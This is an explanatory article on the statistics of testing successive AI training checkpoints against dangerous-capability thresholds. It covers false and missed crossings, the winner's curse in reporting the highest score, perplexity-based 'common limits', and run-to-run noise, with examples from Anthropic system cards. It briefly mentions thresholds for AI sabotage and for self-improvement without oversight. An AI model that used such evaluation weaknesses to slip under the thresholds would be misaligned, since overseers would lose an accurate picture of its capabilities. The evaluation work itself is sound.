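# Repeated testing of AI training checkpoints against fixed capability thresholds

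## How successive versions of a model are tested against a threshold

Developers of large AI models save copies of a model during training and test many of them for dangerous abilities. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that calls for a response, such as stronger security, once a model reaches it. Each test can be wrong because it samples the model's behaviour on a limited number of tasks. The more copies a developer tests, the more likely it is that one will appear to have reached the threshold when none has. Some ways of choosing among the copies also make it easier to miss a model that has reached it. Statisticians faced these problems in drug trials and factory inspection long before AI, and most of the remedies come from that work.

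A checkpoint, which some developers call a "snapshot", is a saved copy of a model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions, solves problems and refuses harmful requests. Refusals interfere with testing, because a refusal to discuss a pathogen doesn't show how much the model knows about it. Developers therefore also prepare a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that produce refusals, and test it for dangerous capabilities. One training run can yield many versions that need separate tests, including checkpoints from different weeks, helpful-only variants, and release candidates, which are the copies the developer is considering for release.

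### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Several developers have published safety frameworks for their most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, and how and when developers will test for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a prespecified level of ability that, once a model reaches it, signals both a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them.

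One threshold in that version was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stricter protections against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic called this package of protections ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). Anthropic committed to treating a model as though it had crossed the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It would then also run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next package up, ASL-4.

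Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons. A second covers models that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The last covers the automation of research, which Anthropic would consider reached if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of such automation.

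Anthropic's response depends on the threshold. For known weapons, it commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. If a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review whenever its published risk report omits information that an external researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt them unilaterally.

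None of these thresholds is defined as a test score, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed one. A developer that wants a measurable threshold has to choose a proxy. Under the older policy, for example, Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model could not yet perform a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own. To turn such a proxy into a score, a developer can choose a set of tasks, mark each one pass or fail, and set a percentage above which it must act. The statistics discussed later start from such a score, but a wrong proxy can mislead even when the statistics are done carefully.

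### When developers run the tests

Early frameworks set testing intervals in terms of both computing power and time. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that one round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation, which means using prompts and tools to draw out a model's best performance. In response, it extended the interval to six months, reasoning that a tight deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Omitting these techniques lowers the score of every version tested without them, however often the tests are run.

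Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model qualified if it met either of two conditions. The first was at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, so that tripling both gives a ninefold increase. The second was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out the model's abilities, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, chose to order a comprehensive assessment.

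The deadlines in version 3.4 concern publication. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from all its models together. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed before.

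Other frameworks have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version ties assessment to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 it relied on regular "early warning" evaluations, with an alert level set low enough that a model would trigger it before reaching the actual threshold between rounds of testing. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, choose trigger points in advance, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development, and run lighter evaluations when a model reaches them. They carry out a full risk assessment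 before the model goes on the European market.

Scheduling tests by compute or calendar date produces a modest number of tests, fixed before anyone sees a result. If tests are instead triggered by an apparent jump in ability, an earlier, noisy score partly determines whether the next test happens.

### Which copies Anthropic tests, and which score counts

Anthropic describes its testing routine in the system card it publishes with each major model. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) reports that the company ran its automated chemical and biological evaluations on multiple snapshots of the model and on a helpful-only version. For each evaluation, it reported the highest score across the snapshots as an estimate of the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Testers also refined their prompts by studying the model's failures, and gave it tools when tasks called for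 them.

Testers have good reason to look for the upper limit of a model's ability. A malicious user will try many prompts and keep whatever works, so an average over clumsy attempts would understate the danger. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the ability of the version that produced it, which changes the test's error rates.

The slower tests could not cover every snapshot. Anthropic ran expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's performance, on a helpful-only version made from one earlier snapshot. It chose that snapshot using the automated evaluations and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed. It also used the automated scores to judge how far the findings applied to the model released to partners, arguing that the two had comparable risk-relevant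 abilities.

Anthropic based the final judgement on the release candidates' capabilities and the trends it had observed during training, rather than on any single score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, describes the same process, in which Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and then makes a determination from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Anthropic adds that it may omit costly work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability.

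Anthropic's judgement of a model can differ considerably from the model's scores, as it did in the Opus 5 assessment. Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on automated chemical and biological evaluations, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this domain, and that Opus 5 did not reach the threshold for novel weapons. A newer model also does not always score higher on every test. Mythos Preview continued to perform strongly on most of the automated tests of knowledge relevant to known biological weapons, but Anthropic found it weaker than two earlier and generally less capable models on a test about evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

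Anthropic has put less weight on single pass-or-fail results since it adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. According to the Mythos Preview card, earlier versions required Anthropic to decide for every model whether a given level of safeguards applied, so it presented each evaluation as one that could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the newer policy requires more of it on overall risk. Its cards now set out the evidence on capabilities, the judgement on thresholds and the consequences for the latest Risk Report.

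The tests had also become less decisive. Earlier in the same month, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automating entry-level AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By April, Mythos Preview was reaching the top of many of the most objectively scored evaluations, so Anthropic had to rely on performance trends, which it called highly noisy and backward-looking, and on its staff's impressions. Where the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, exactly when a model crosses it matters less, and Anthropic may analyse the question in less detail.

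This limits what better statistics can do for a developer in Anthropic's position. If every version passes a test, the results can't show which version is stronger, whatever the error rate. Error control helps most when scores still vary below the maximum and someone has to act on them. Looking at the trend across versions doesn't avoid the problem, because the trend is made up of the same noisy scores.

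### A proposal for limits that all developers would share

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of fixed line. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a text consists of N tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes), and the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ in the light of everything before it, then the log-perplexity is

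L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

This quantity is also called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. A better predictor gives the actual text higher probabilities and so has a lower loss. Models therefore approach a limit of this kind from above.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models enter a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 in log-perplexity, but admits not knowing what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

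The most immediate problem with a fixed limit on loss per token is comparing models from different companies. As Davidmanheim pointed out, Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second looks much closer to any fixed limit even though it predicts no better. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

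Perplexity also doesn't measure the effects of post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's own graph showed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, during which OpenAI's models improved mostly through post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A loss limit would have captured very little of that improvement.

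Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argued that developers could game the perplexity measure. A model that never produces the letter Z would be nearly as capable as any other, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some real text. An auditor would notice such a crude trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worried that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and could then catch up very quickly if it lapsed. They still favoured the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance.

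Anthropic replied on 4 December through its chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and welcomed work on shared measures, with the aim of avoiding AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but said a complete regime would need to mitigate three drawbacks of using it as the basis for a limit.

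The proposal has a statistical advantage because a loss averages over every token in a text. A large body of text can therefore make its sampling error very small, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities may consist of a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. This advantage depends on having enough text, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the held-out data behind its graph was small. Even a precise loss would not show what a model at that loss can do, which the task-based tests are meant to measure.

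### What a score can establish

One example illustrates the statistical ideas behind all the later methods. A developer has 100 tasks that each checkpoint either passes or fails, sets the threshold at 80%, and tests 20 checkpoints during a training run.

Every version has a true pass rate, written p: the share of tasks it would pass if the developer could test it on unlimited tasks of the same kind. Nobody observes p. The developer observes a score, the share of passes among n tasks, which is an estimate of p. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth. If the tasks are independent draws from the same pool, it equals

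√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a version with a true pass rate of 80% and a test of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 19 in 20 scores fall within two standard errors of the true pass rate, so this version will usually score between 72% and 88%. Because the standard error depends on the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks. Real tests have other sources of noise that the formula leaves out.

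The obvious rule is to declare a crossing when a version scores 80% or more. Under that rule, a version with a true pass rate of 75% has about a 15% chance of a false crossing, which is a score at or above the threshold when the true pass rate is below it. A version with a true pass rate of exactly 80% has about a 44% chance of scoring below 80%, which is a missed crossing.

A hypothesis test makes the choice between these errors explicit. The developer starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data provide strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the true pass rate is below 80%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Since the null hypothesis covers many possible pass rates, the developer computes the p-value at its edge, 80%, where high scores are most likely. Scores of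 84, 87 and 90 then have p-values of 0.19, 0.047 and 0.006. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is not the probability that it is true, although people often read it that way.

Before the test, the developer also picks a significance level, the highest probability it will tolerate of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. At the usual 5% level, the developer rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which in the example means a score of at least 87. A version below the threshold then has an under 5% chance of a false crossing in one test.

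That protection reduces the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a crossing that has really happened. A version with a true pass rate of 85%, comfortably past the threshold, scores 87 or more only about 35% of the time. At a true pass rate of 90%, the power rises to about 88%. Lengthening the test to 400 tasks at the same significance level raises the power at a true pass rate of 85% from about 35% to about 82%.

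A cautious developer may prefer to reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the version has reached the threshold until the data show otherwise. At the 5% level, the developer can then conclude that the version is below the threshold only if it scores 72 or less. The last column of this table gives the probability of that result, and the two columns before it give the probability of declaring a crossing under the other rules.

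| True pass rate | Score of 80 or more | Score of 87 or more | Score of 72 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | under 1% | 70% |
| 75% | 15% | under 1% | 28% |
| 80% | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| 85% | 93% | 35% | under 1% |
| 90% | over 99% | 88% | under 1% |

With 100 tasks, a score from 73 to 86 rejects neither null hypothesis. The test then doesn't establish whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the outcome depends on the developer's policy. The burden of proof in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy corresponds to the reversed null hypothesis, so a model in this range would have counted as having crossed. A developer that waits for proof of a crossing would treat the same model as safe.

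## How repeated tests multiply false and missed crossings

Those error rates describe one test of one version, but a developer who tests 20 checkpoints runs the risk 20 times. Suppose that all 20 have a true pass rate of 70%, well below the threshold, and that the developer declares a crossing whenever a checkpoint passes 80 or more of the 100 tasks. The number of passes has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The chance of a false crossing in one test is therefore the sum of

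C(100, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

over every k from 80 to 100, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 100. The sum is 0.0165, or 1.65%.

Each test has about a 1 in 60 chance of a false crossing. If the errors are independent, so that a lucky score for one checkpoint makes a lucky score for another no more likely, the chance that all 20 checkpoints stay below 80 is 0.9835²⁰, or about 72%. In the remaining 28% of such training runs, at least one checkpoint falsely appears to cross.

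### How false crossings accumulate

Let a be the chance of a false crossing for one version and m the number of versions. Each version avoids a false crossing with probability 1 − a. Independent probabilities multiply, so all m versions avoid one with probability (1 − a)ᵐ, and the chance of at least one false crossing is

1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

Statisticians call the chance of at least one false rejection among a group of tests the family-wise error rate. It grows quickly with the number of tests, even when each one uses the usual 5% significance level. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 40% for ten independent tests at that level. For 20 tests, it is 64%.

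Testing every version on new data does not remove the problem. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to AI data-analysis agents that developers keep updating. Even if the developer checks each update on freshly simulated data, the chance of approving at least one bad update approaches certainty as the updates continue, because each check, though valid on its own, still has some chance of error.

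The formula needs independence, which checkpoints from one training run are unlikely to have. A simpler bound does without it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The chance of at least one false crossing is therefore at most

m × a,

however the errors depend on one another. For the 20 checkpoints the bound is 33%, not far above the 28% under independence. The errors would reach the bound only if no two checkpoints ever crossed falsely in the same run. If all 20 checkpoints always got the same score, testing them all would be no riskier than testing one, and the figure would stay at 1.65%.

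Sun and colleagues give an example from studies of whether two drug products deliver the same amount of a substance to the body. They consider two heavily overlapping tests, each with an error rate near 5%. An analyst who tries the second test whenever the first fails has an error rate of 5.87%, compared with 9.75% if the tests were independent.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated up to 100 candidate updates to a model, each slightly more harmful than their tolerance allowed. They tested every candidate at the 5% level on 2,048 observations. When any passing candidate could be released, testing 100 candidates led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. By the formula above, that corresponds to an error rate of only about 3.6% per candidate. The simulated candidates had independent errors, so real checkpoints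 that resemble one another would probably lead to a harmful release less often.

Real checkpoints also tend to improve during training, so a differs from one to the next. Suppose the true pass rate climbs one point at a time from 56% to 75% over the 20 checkpoints. No checkpoint has reached the threshold, but the chance of at least one false crossing is about 36% if the errors are independent. Testing only the last five would give 34%. The early checkpoints add almost nothing to the risk, so the number of tests alone doesn't predict it well. The risk is much higher if a run levels off just short of the threshold, since 20 checkpoints at 75% produce at least one false crossing about 96% of the time.

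### Why the highest score is too high

A developer who reports the highest score among several versions faces another form of the same problem. The highest score is always at least as high as the score of the version that is truly best. Its average is therefore at least that version's true pass rate, and usually higher, because another version sometimes outscores the best one by chance. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this excess, known as the winner's curse, from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions.

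When the versions are equally good, the average highest score is approximately

p + κₘ × standard error,

where κₘ is the average maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. They warn that the common shortcut √(2 ln m) works only for large m; for four draws it gives 1.67. For 20 draws κ is about 1.87. At a true pass rate of 70% the standard error on 100 tasks is 4.6 points, which gives the last column of this table.

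| Versions tested, all at 70% | At least one false crossing, if independent | Upper bound under any dependence | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65% | 1.65% | 70 |
| 4 | 6% | 7% | 75 |
| 20 | 28% | 33% | 78 |
| 100 | 81% | 100% | 81 |

Each additional version tested raises the highest score by less, on average. Going from 20 versions to 100 adds only about three points, but that is enough to put the average highest score above the threshold.

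This bias is largest when the checkpoints are equally capable. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for models that compete on accumulated scores, that real differences between them can only reduce it. If one checkpoint is far better than the rest, it nearly always gets the top score, so luck has little effect on which one is chosen. Luck matters more late in training, when successive checkpoints barely differ.

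Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction and kept the best-scoring one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang then tested the resulting instruction on 600 questions not used in the choice. In the first round, the apparent gain exceeded the real one by an average of 9.1 percentage points when the choice was based on 16 questions, 3.2 points with 64 questions and 0.1 points with 256. Their model of selection under noise had implied 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. The agreement holds only on average, because individual settings differed from those values by several points.

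Part of that overstatement arises because a rewrite has to look like an improvement. A threshold has the same effect even when only one version is tested. A version with a true pass rate of 70% reaches an 80-point threshold only on a lucky test, and when it does, it scores 81 on average. The scores that trigger a response therefore overestimate its true pass rate by an average of 11 points.

The highest result can also be too low if the tests err in only one direction. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluator who takes the most severe danger that any test detects as the estimate of a system's danger. They assume that a test for something beyond the system's ability always fails, so luck can never push the estimate above the truth. Tests can still miss an ability that is there. If the tests have a constant sensitivity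 r, the chance that a system at a distance d past the threshold remains undetected is

e⁻ʳᵈ.

If r is 0.2 per point, testing would miss a system five points past the threshold 37% of the time. Weak prompting and missing tools cause missed crossings, and developers who report the highest score are trying to offset them. Random variation in scores causes false crossings. Both errors occur in practice, and knowing the size of one doesn't help estimate the size of the other, so nobody can assume that they cancel.

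### How missed crossings accumulate

Suppose a developer has three release candidates, each with a true pass rate of exactly 80%, which meets the threshold. Each still scores below 80 about 44% of the time. If the developer may release any candidate that scores below the threshold, it needs only one such score. The chance that all three score 80 or more is 0.56³, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one scores below 80 is about 82%.

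A developer can reach this result in good faith, believing that it is choosing the least dangerous candidate when the candidates are equally dangerous and only their scores differ. If it keeps making equally capable candidates until one scores below 80, it will need 2.3 on average. The effect is smaller for models further past the threshold. With three candidates at 85%, the chance that at least one scores below 80 is about 19%.

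How often a developer releases a harmful version depends heavily on what it must show before treating the version as safe. Zhang and colleagues compared three rules in a simulation where one update was very slightly worse than their tolerance allowed. With 512 observations, a rule that compared the score directly with the tolerance released the harmful update 41% of the time. A rule that released it unless there was statistically significant evidence of harm did so 93% of the time. A rule that required significant evidence of safety released it 2.9% of the time. The corresponding figures in the running example, for a version exactly at 80%, are similar at about 44%, 95% and 3%.

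The usual remedy for the growth in false crossings is to demand stronger evidence from each test. If the tests look for evidence of danger, this makes missed crossings more common. Zhang and colleagues divided their test into 32 parts, such as different languages or groups of customers, and tightened the standard for detecting harm in each part to allow for the number of tests. The rule of releasing an update unless the tests detected harm then let the harmful update through 99.7% of the time.

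*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of dangerous capabilities should prioritize avoiding missed crossings, because overlooking a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and publishing results both with and without correction. This is sensible for a developer who tests for evidence of danger, but it doesn't prevent false crossings. Making danger the null hypothesis avoids the conflict between correcting for multiple tests and catching real crossings, because a stricter standard then protects against missed crossings.

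A developer that requires low scores from several versions before judging a model safe will often fail to clear models that are safe. If three versions with a true pass rate of 70% must all score 72 or less, they will all do so only about 35% of the time.

### Four ways to turn many scores into one decision

A developer with several scores needs a rule for which ones count. Four simple rules are to declare a crossing if any version scores 80 or more, to look only at the last version, to average the scores, or to let the developer choose the version. The table compares these rules for three equally capable versions with independent errors. In the middle column, each version has a true pass rate of 75%, so any declared crossing is false. In the last column, each has a true pass rate of exactly 80%, so failing to declare a crossing is a miss.

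| Decision rule | False crossing, all at 75% | Missed crossing, all at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Any version scores 80 or more | 38% | 9% |
| The last version scores 80 or more | 15% | 44% |
| The average is 80 or more | 2% | 47% |
| The developer chooses which score counts | under 1% to 38% | 9% to 82% |

Counting a crossing by any version produces more false crossings, but it also gives the best protection against missed ones, since all three versions would have to score low by chance. A developer who considers unnecessary safeguards a minor burden might reasonably accept the extra false crossings. The trade-off gets worse as the number of versions grows. At 20 versions, the rule is almost certain to produce a false crossing in a run that has levelled off at 75%.

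Comparing only the final checkpoint with the threshold keeps the error rates of a single test, provided the developer chooses which checkpoint is final before seeing any scores. A developer that can train a little longer after a high score and test again is in effect choosing among checkpoints. The rule also leaves out earlier checkpoints, although a thief could steal one or staff could use one internally.

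Averaging reduces random error, so it produces few false crossings here. The table shows a high rate of missed crossings because the versions are placed exactly at the threshold, where even a very precise average falls short about half the time. Averaging has a more serious weakness when ability is rising. If the true pass rate climbs one point at a time from 66% to 85% over 20 checkpoints, the last six have reached the 80% threshold, but the average true pass rate for the run is 75.5%. The average score will almost never reach 80%, and making it more precise only makes a missed crossing more likely.

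The choice of score can inflate either error, depending on which result the developer wants. Always relying on the highest score is the same as counting any crossing, while always relying on the lowest raises the chance of a missed crossing to 82%. Sun and colleagues prove a bound for an AI analyst that can follow any of a fixed set of procedures. However the analyst chooses, its error rate is at most that of a rule that rejects whenever any of the procedures would reject. An auditor can therefore bound the risk of a false crossing without knowing the developer's motives, given a complete list of the versions the developer might have relied on. The chance that at least one version scores too low similarly bounds the risk of a missed crossing.

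### Claude Opus 5 and a margin of 0.002

The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the model's scores on two long virology tasks, which test whether an AI system can design the complete process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one task, just above that threshold, and 0.872 on the other. Both figures are the highest among several snapshots.

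The first result exceeds the benchmark by 0.2 percentage points. If the score were as noisy as one in the running example, with a standard error of 4 points, that margin would be a twentieth of a standard error. The real test has a different format and may be much more precise, but it would have to be extremely precise to distinguish a 0.2-point margin from noise. If Anthropic had taken the highest score from four equally capable snapshots, that score would overstate their ability by 1.03 standard errors on average, so a standard error of about 0.2 points would be enough to explain the whole margin. The overstatement would be smaller if the snapshots differed in ability. Anthropic's account of the result doesn't include the number of snapshots or a standard error, so readers can't use it to calculate how much to correct the score.

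The reported score may be a maximum over repeated attempts as well as over snapshots. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported scores on the same two tasks as a "max of 5", and also reported the highest score across snapshots. If it scored Opus 5 in the same way and compared four snapshots, 0.802 was the best of 20 results. Taking the best of five attempts does not inflate the estimate if the question is what a user could achieve in five attempts, but that does not justify choosing the luckiest snapshot when the question is what one particular snapshot can do.

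Earlier results on the first task also suggest caution about small differences. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, below the older Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Sonnet 4.5 (0.89), even though Anthropic described it as its strongest biology model to date. Changes in the test software can move scores too. When Anthropic updated a related multiple-choice virology test for its September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic did not consider those shifts meaningful, though they were 15 to 20 times as large as the margin on the virology task.

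The result suggests that at least one snapshot of Opus 5 performed close to the benchmark, but it doesn't establish whether any snapshot's true level was above or below 0.80. The score of 0.872 on the second task is stronger evidence because only a much larger error could explain it. Anthropic picked the highest score separately for each evaluation, so the two results may have come from different snapshots, in which case no single snapshot would have matched both scores.

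Anthropic treated Opus 5 as able to help with known biological weapons, and applied the corresponding safeguards, because it was broadly more capable than earlier models that had received the same cautious treatment. A score of 0.798, just below the 0.80 line, would have given Anthropic no reason to do otherwise. Even under its older policy, Anthropic used that line as one reference point, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision on the capability threshold after considering all the evidence.

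### When a test finds no failures

Some safety tests count harmful answers instead of successful tasks. Even zero, the most reassuring result, can be a missed crossing. Suppose that a developer's limit is one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts and that a model is exactly at the limit. Each prompt has a 99.9% chance of producing a harmless answer, so the chance of no harmful answers on n independent prompts is 0.999ⁿ. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that this chance is 73.1% for 313 prompts, the size of a public test called StrongREJECT. For AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, it is still 59.4%.

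At this harm rate, a test needs about 3,000 prompts to keep the chance of a false clean result below 5%. At a rate of one in 100, it needs only 299, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large. The tests are therefore adequate for fairly common harms but much too small for rare ones. A developer who finds no harmful answers can report an upper limit on the harm rate instead of zero. If there are none in 520 prompts, the true rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and prompts written from the same few templates provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

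A clean test result is even weaker evidence of safety when a developer chooses among several versions. If three versions all have a harm rate of one in 1,000 and each faces 313 independent prompts, the chance that at least one records no failures is about 98%. A developer who then releases a version with no recorded failures has learned almost nothing about whether it is safer than the other two.

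Kaur points out that a skilled campaign to provoke harmful behaviour can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts if it usually succeeds against a dangerous model and rarely against a safe one. If each campaign succeeds against a dangerous model nine times in ten, two independent campaigns would both miss it one time in 100. The developer has to count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply.

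## How noisy and how correlated checkpoint scores are

In the running example, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and most of the calculations so far treat the errors of different checkpoints as independent. Real tests depart from both assumptions. A score depends on which tasks the developer sampled, randomness in the model's answers, the graders and computers used, and small changes in the model from one training step to the next. Some of these affect each checkpoint separately, while others shift all the checkpoints' scores in the same direction.

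### Tasks and attempts

A model that passes 80% of tasks overall may pass some of them every time, some never and others now and then. Write pᵢ for the chance that a version passes task i on one attempt. Let B be the variance of pᵢ across all tasks of the same kind. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between repeated attempts at the same task. If a developer draws n tasks independently and allows K attempts at each, the variance of the score is

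B/n + W/(nK).

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls B the data variance and W the prediction variance. More attempts per task shrink only the W term, while more tasks shrink both terms. With one attempt at each pass-or-fail task, B and W always add up to p(1 − p), so the 4-point standard error already includes both.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

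Repeated attempts help less when a model is more consistent on each task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of a Claude Sonnet model on 87 agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so about 78% came from differences between tasks. Suppose that in the running example the true pass rate is 80% and differences between tasks account for 80% of the variance. Five attempts at each of the 100 tasks would reduce the standard error only from 4.0 points to 3.7, and unlimited attempts would leave it at 3.6. Using the same 500 attempts on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 1.8.

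Rerunning a test can make its score look much more precise than it is. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It passed 42 every time, failed six every time and passed the other two on four of the five runs. Those results imply a run-to-run standard error of just over 1 point. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of what the test is meant to cover, the full standard error is about 4.7 points.

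Models in the middle of a test's range tend to be less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, chosen for being mid-range, five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The model passed 15 combinations every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Extra attempts are more useful when results vary this much.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of run-to-run variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran coding agents ten times per configuration on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most probable next word fragment, did not remove the variation. One agent, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation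 of 1.1 points between runs. At that pass rate, the sampling formula for 500 tasks gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points. Roughly three-quarters of the variance would therefore come from the draw of tasks, which rerunning the same tasks doesn't measure.

According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Those figures are for gains on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show how many runs would establish a gain on software bugs in general.

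Scores on smaller tests can vary more. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up software, reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds. Its top agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, so it would have crossed a threshold between 35% and 40% in one of three identical rounds. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), an analysis of agents on scientific tasks, about 54% of the variance among genuine attempts came from rerunning the same configuration rather than from differences between configurations. Higher-scoring configurations varied less.

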